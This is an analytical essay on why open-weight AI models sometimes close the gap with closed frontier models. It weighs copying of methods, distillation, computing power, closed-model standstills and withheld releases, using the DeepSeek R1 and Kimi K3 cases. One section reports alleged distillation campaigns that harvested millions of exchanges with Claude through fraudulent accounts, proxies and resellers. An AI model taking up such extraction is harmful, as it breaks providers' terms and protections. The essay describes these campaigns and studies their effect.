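When a closed developer announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn that the method works, which gives them a reason to rebuild it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect.

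The clearest example began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to think through problems. In this method, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that earn a reward. On 20 November, 69 days later, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and promised open versions soon. It scored 52.5% on AIME, a US school mathematics competition, against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, but trailed OpenAI on graduate-level science and real-world coding. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) after o1-preview.

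If copying causes a jump, several developers should catch up within a few months of each other, mainly on tasks where the new method helps. The gain should be temporary, because closed developers keep improving their models after rivals copy them. The R1 episode fits all three predictions. Several other companies released reasoning models within months, and R1-Lite-Preview did best in mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. The lag on ECI then grew from 34 days at R1's release to 162 days at its May update. The cycles Cloutier and colleagues describe depend on the same mechanism.

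Evidence that DeepSeek had started work on R1 before September 2024 would count against copying. The reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 did come from earlier DeepSeek research, but the release dates can't show when the project began.

### Training on a closed model's outputs

Distillation here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with US models against the owners' terms.

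In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

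The table compares Anthropic's figures with the number of times each company raised the open frontier on ECI between January and July 2026. The US think tank SCSP collected the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | New open records on ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 0 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 0 |
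| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No figure | 2 |

The companies with the most alleged exchanges did not set the records. This is weak evidence against a simple link between the amount of copying and success, because the figures cover only exchanges that Anthropic detected on its own models, and they cover different periods.

The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and says that it significantly shortens their development time, but gives no figure. But most of the US models it lists as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

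*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. DeepSeek's researchers gave a more specific answer when the journal *Nature* reviewed their R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, they denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that its base model, the general model on which they built R1, had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a statement in which DeepSeek said that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models.

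*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains stronger evidence than the denial. DeepSeek also trained a version, R1-Zero, without any worked examples of reasoning, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. So most of R1's mathematical skill didn't depend on copied reasoning, except for whatever the base model had picked up from the web.

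*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect of distillation on a small open-weight model. When trained on questions and answers alone, the model scored 3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Training on worked solutions from three closed models raised this to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, which is harder, the score rose only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Training on summaries of the reasoning improved the model less than training on full solutions. The results show that closed models' outputs can be very useful for training a weak model, but Kimi and DeepSeek start from a much higher level.

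For larger models, Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the computing power needed several-fold, though it calls the evidence "patchy". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that outputs from closed models mainly help a developer get started in a new subject, and matter less as reinforcement learning provides more of the final performance.

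None of this work measures how many days distillation takes off the lag, and estimates could differ widely, as the disagreement over Kimi K3 shows. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact because it came out too late. Moonshot announced the model 37 days after Fable 5's release, which would have left time for some late fine-tuning but hardly for more.

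If distillation causes a jump, an open model should improve soon after outsiders get access to a stronger closed model, and it should improve most on the kinds of tasks they gave that model. According to a White House memo described in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, distilled models can appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. Open models lag less on public tests than on private ones, but training towards public tests would also produce this pattern.

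If an open-weight model caught up with a closed model that outsiders couldn't use, that would be evidence against distillation as the cause. Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones, a cyber range, was nearly such a case, because the first closed model to reach K3's level there was Claude Mythos Preview, which had restricted access. But GPT-5.5 could also complete the range, and anyone could buy access to it from April.

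### More computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers whether poorer developers can make up for a tenfold shortfall with their own ideas, borrowed ones or distillation. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. Borrowed ideas often don't, because closed developers can also read open developers' papers and study their models. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would have to start a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Closed developers would keep advancing during that time. Epoch AI concludes that the three approaches probably can't cover a tenfold shortfall, though it doesn't rule out that they could if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

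Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has. This argument explains a persistent lag better than a sudden drop in the gap. Computing power could still cause a jump if an open developer obtained far more of it and trained a much larger model. The improvement should be broad and include factual knowledge, which small distilled models often lack.

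R1 counts against this explanation because it made a jump without a large increase in computing power. Its reasoning training cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American. The extra training added about 5% to the cost, yet R1 scored 6.6 ECI points higher than the previous open record. These figures may leave out many experiments, but the final run clearly wasn't much larger. DeepSeek could show a reasoning model in less than three months because it didn't need to train a new base model first.

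Kimi K3 is a more plausible case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But its lag on ECI was only 27 days shorter than expected from earlier releases, so there may have been no jump.

### A closed frontier that stands still

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

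A standstill like this first makes the lag look longer, because successive open models match the same closed one. When an open model passes the leader's score, the lag drops by the full length of the standstill in one day. Two open models scoring just below and just above GPT-4 would match closed models released about a year apart, even if their scores differed by only a tenth of a point.

Slow progress in closed models has a milder version of this effect. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. A seven-point gain by an open developer equals 14 months of closed progress at the slower pace and six months at the faster one.

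If a standstill in closed models caused a drop, the chart should show a long flat stretch on the closed staircase just above the open model's previous score. Steady closed progress would be evidence against this explanation. R1's drop on ECI does not fit it, because o1, the closed model R1 matched, was only 34 days old.

A standstill is the easiest of the five causes to recognise because it shows in the dates of the closed releases, but the reason for it is harder to establish. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead, or that competition has since become fiercer. OpenAI might also have had a better model that it chose not to release.

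### Holding finished models back

A developer may hold a finished model until a rival's launch, an event or a funding round. If open-weight or closed developers change how long they wait, this can look like a change in skill, as the delays between training and release showed earlier.

There is good evidence that some models exist well before the public can use them. DeepSeek had R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site 61 days before it published R1's weights. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement. The security expert Alex Stamos suggested in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese companies may also have much better models in private.

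The reasons for waiting are harder to prove. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 seven days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, but the timing could be a coincidence. New models have taken the lead on ECI about every seven weeks since early 2024, so an open release on a random day would have roughly a one in seven chance of falling in the week after a new model took the lead. Only internal records could show that Moonshot had a finished model and waited.

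If the jumps happen because developers wait to release models, releases should cluster around launches and events, and any drop in the lag should reverse once the other side releases the models it held back. In July, scaling01 suggested that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier because Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but the lag at release on the Progress Index still fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which seems to count against the suggestion.

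If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 by mid-July, as scaling01 presumed, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached its level at least 110 days later. Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.5, but without knowing when OpenAI finished that model, we can't tell whether Moonshot got faster at catching up or Anthropic waited longer than OpenAI to release its model.

### Different causes, the same two releases

Suppose an open developer releases one model in January, nine months behind the closed frontier, and another in July, five months behind. Closed developers improve at a steady rate throughout. Any of the following could have happened.

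| Cause | What the developer did | How its skill changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Adopted a new method in April | Jumped within a few weeks |
| Distillation | Trained on closed outputs from February to June | Rose quickly for several months |
| Computing power | Used a larger cluster from March | Rose quickly for several months |
| Release timing | Finished the first model in September, five months behind, and held it until January | Rose at the same rate as closed models |

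All four produce the same dates, scores and lags, with a net catch-up of four months, even though the last developer never got closer to the frontier. More precise benchmarks wouldn't help tell them apart, because the scores in the table are already assumed to be exact. A standstill would look different because the closed releases would differ.

Several causes can also work together. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had announced the idea behind o1, and it later accused DeepSeek of extracting its reasoning. DeepSeek also showed a preview two months before it published the weights. We can't tell from the release dates how much of the 130 days to attribute to copying the idea, to distillation, or to waiting to publish.

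The record also can't show whether skill grew smoothly between releases. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper plots R1-Zero's score over 10,400 training steps. The score rose gradually during training but jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of the model's answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. If DeepSeek had released only the base model and the final one, the whole rise would have looked like a single step in the release record.

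Comparing more companies or subjects doesn't reveal what caused a jump. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve more in categories where they trail their competitors. Copying, distillation or extra investment in weak areas could all produce that pattern, and the researchers accept that observational data can't identify the mechanism. Chance could contribute too, because an unluckily low score will probably be higher next time.

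### Data that could separate them

Training dates would be the most useful addition to release data. A project that began before the closed release can't have started as a copy of it, and the end date would show how long the developer waited before releasing the model. Developers should report computing power separately for the base model, later training and experiments, since a single total would hide a change like R1's.

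Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training. The R1 paper names three intermediate versions, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. If a developer dated its checkpoints and outside testers ran them all on the same benchmarks, the results would show whether skill grew steadily or jumped when the developer introduced a new method, added data or allowed longer answers.

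Measuring distillation's effect on the lag requires an experiment. A developer could train the same base model twice with the same computing power, once on outputs from a closed model and once on the best available substitute. If the first version scored two ECI points higher, that would equal about 1.7 months of progress by closed models at 14 points a year. This estimate would apply only to that model and substitute.

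Testing open and closed models every month during development would show when their capabilities improved, which would help to distinguish progress from delays in release. The AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 came too late to show when the model reached the measured level of capability.

### What each cause implies for the next jump

If copying drives the jumps, the next one should follow the next new method from a closed developer. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview, but that is only one case. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning in about two weeks, which suggests that methods compatible with existing base models could spread much faster. A method that requires a new base model would probably take at least three months longer.

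Cutting off access to closed outputs would test how much distillation matters. If the US agencies are right that it is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, the lag should grow noticeably over the next few releases. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) expects a much smaller effect, because Chinese developers could pay experts to write examples instead and because the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Lambert adds that open models can also serve as teachers. If they are right, the lag would grow mainly in new subjects where open developers have few good examples, and much less in mathematics and coding.

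A complete cut-off would be hard to achieve. Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after US companies tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with closed models, and Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct extraction (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). If the lag then stayed flat, distillation might have mattered little or the ban might have failed. If the lag grew, an analyst would have to check that chip controls hadn't tightened at the same time.

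If computing power is the main limit, the next lasting jump would need many more chips, whether bought, rented, smuggled or made in China. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap between US and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. It also warned that closed developers could pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up their research.

A standstill would give a different warning, because the lag would grow before it suddenly fell. Recent ECI leaders have typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, so passing one leader's score usually cuts the lag by about seven weeks. If a model led for a year, as GPT-4 did, passing its score would cut the lag by far more.

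Held-back models are the hardest to plan for, since a developer can release one on any day. Previews on a chat site or paid service are the best public warning. DeepSeek's preview came 61 days before it released R1's weights, but Moonshot's came only 12 days before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
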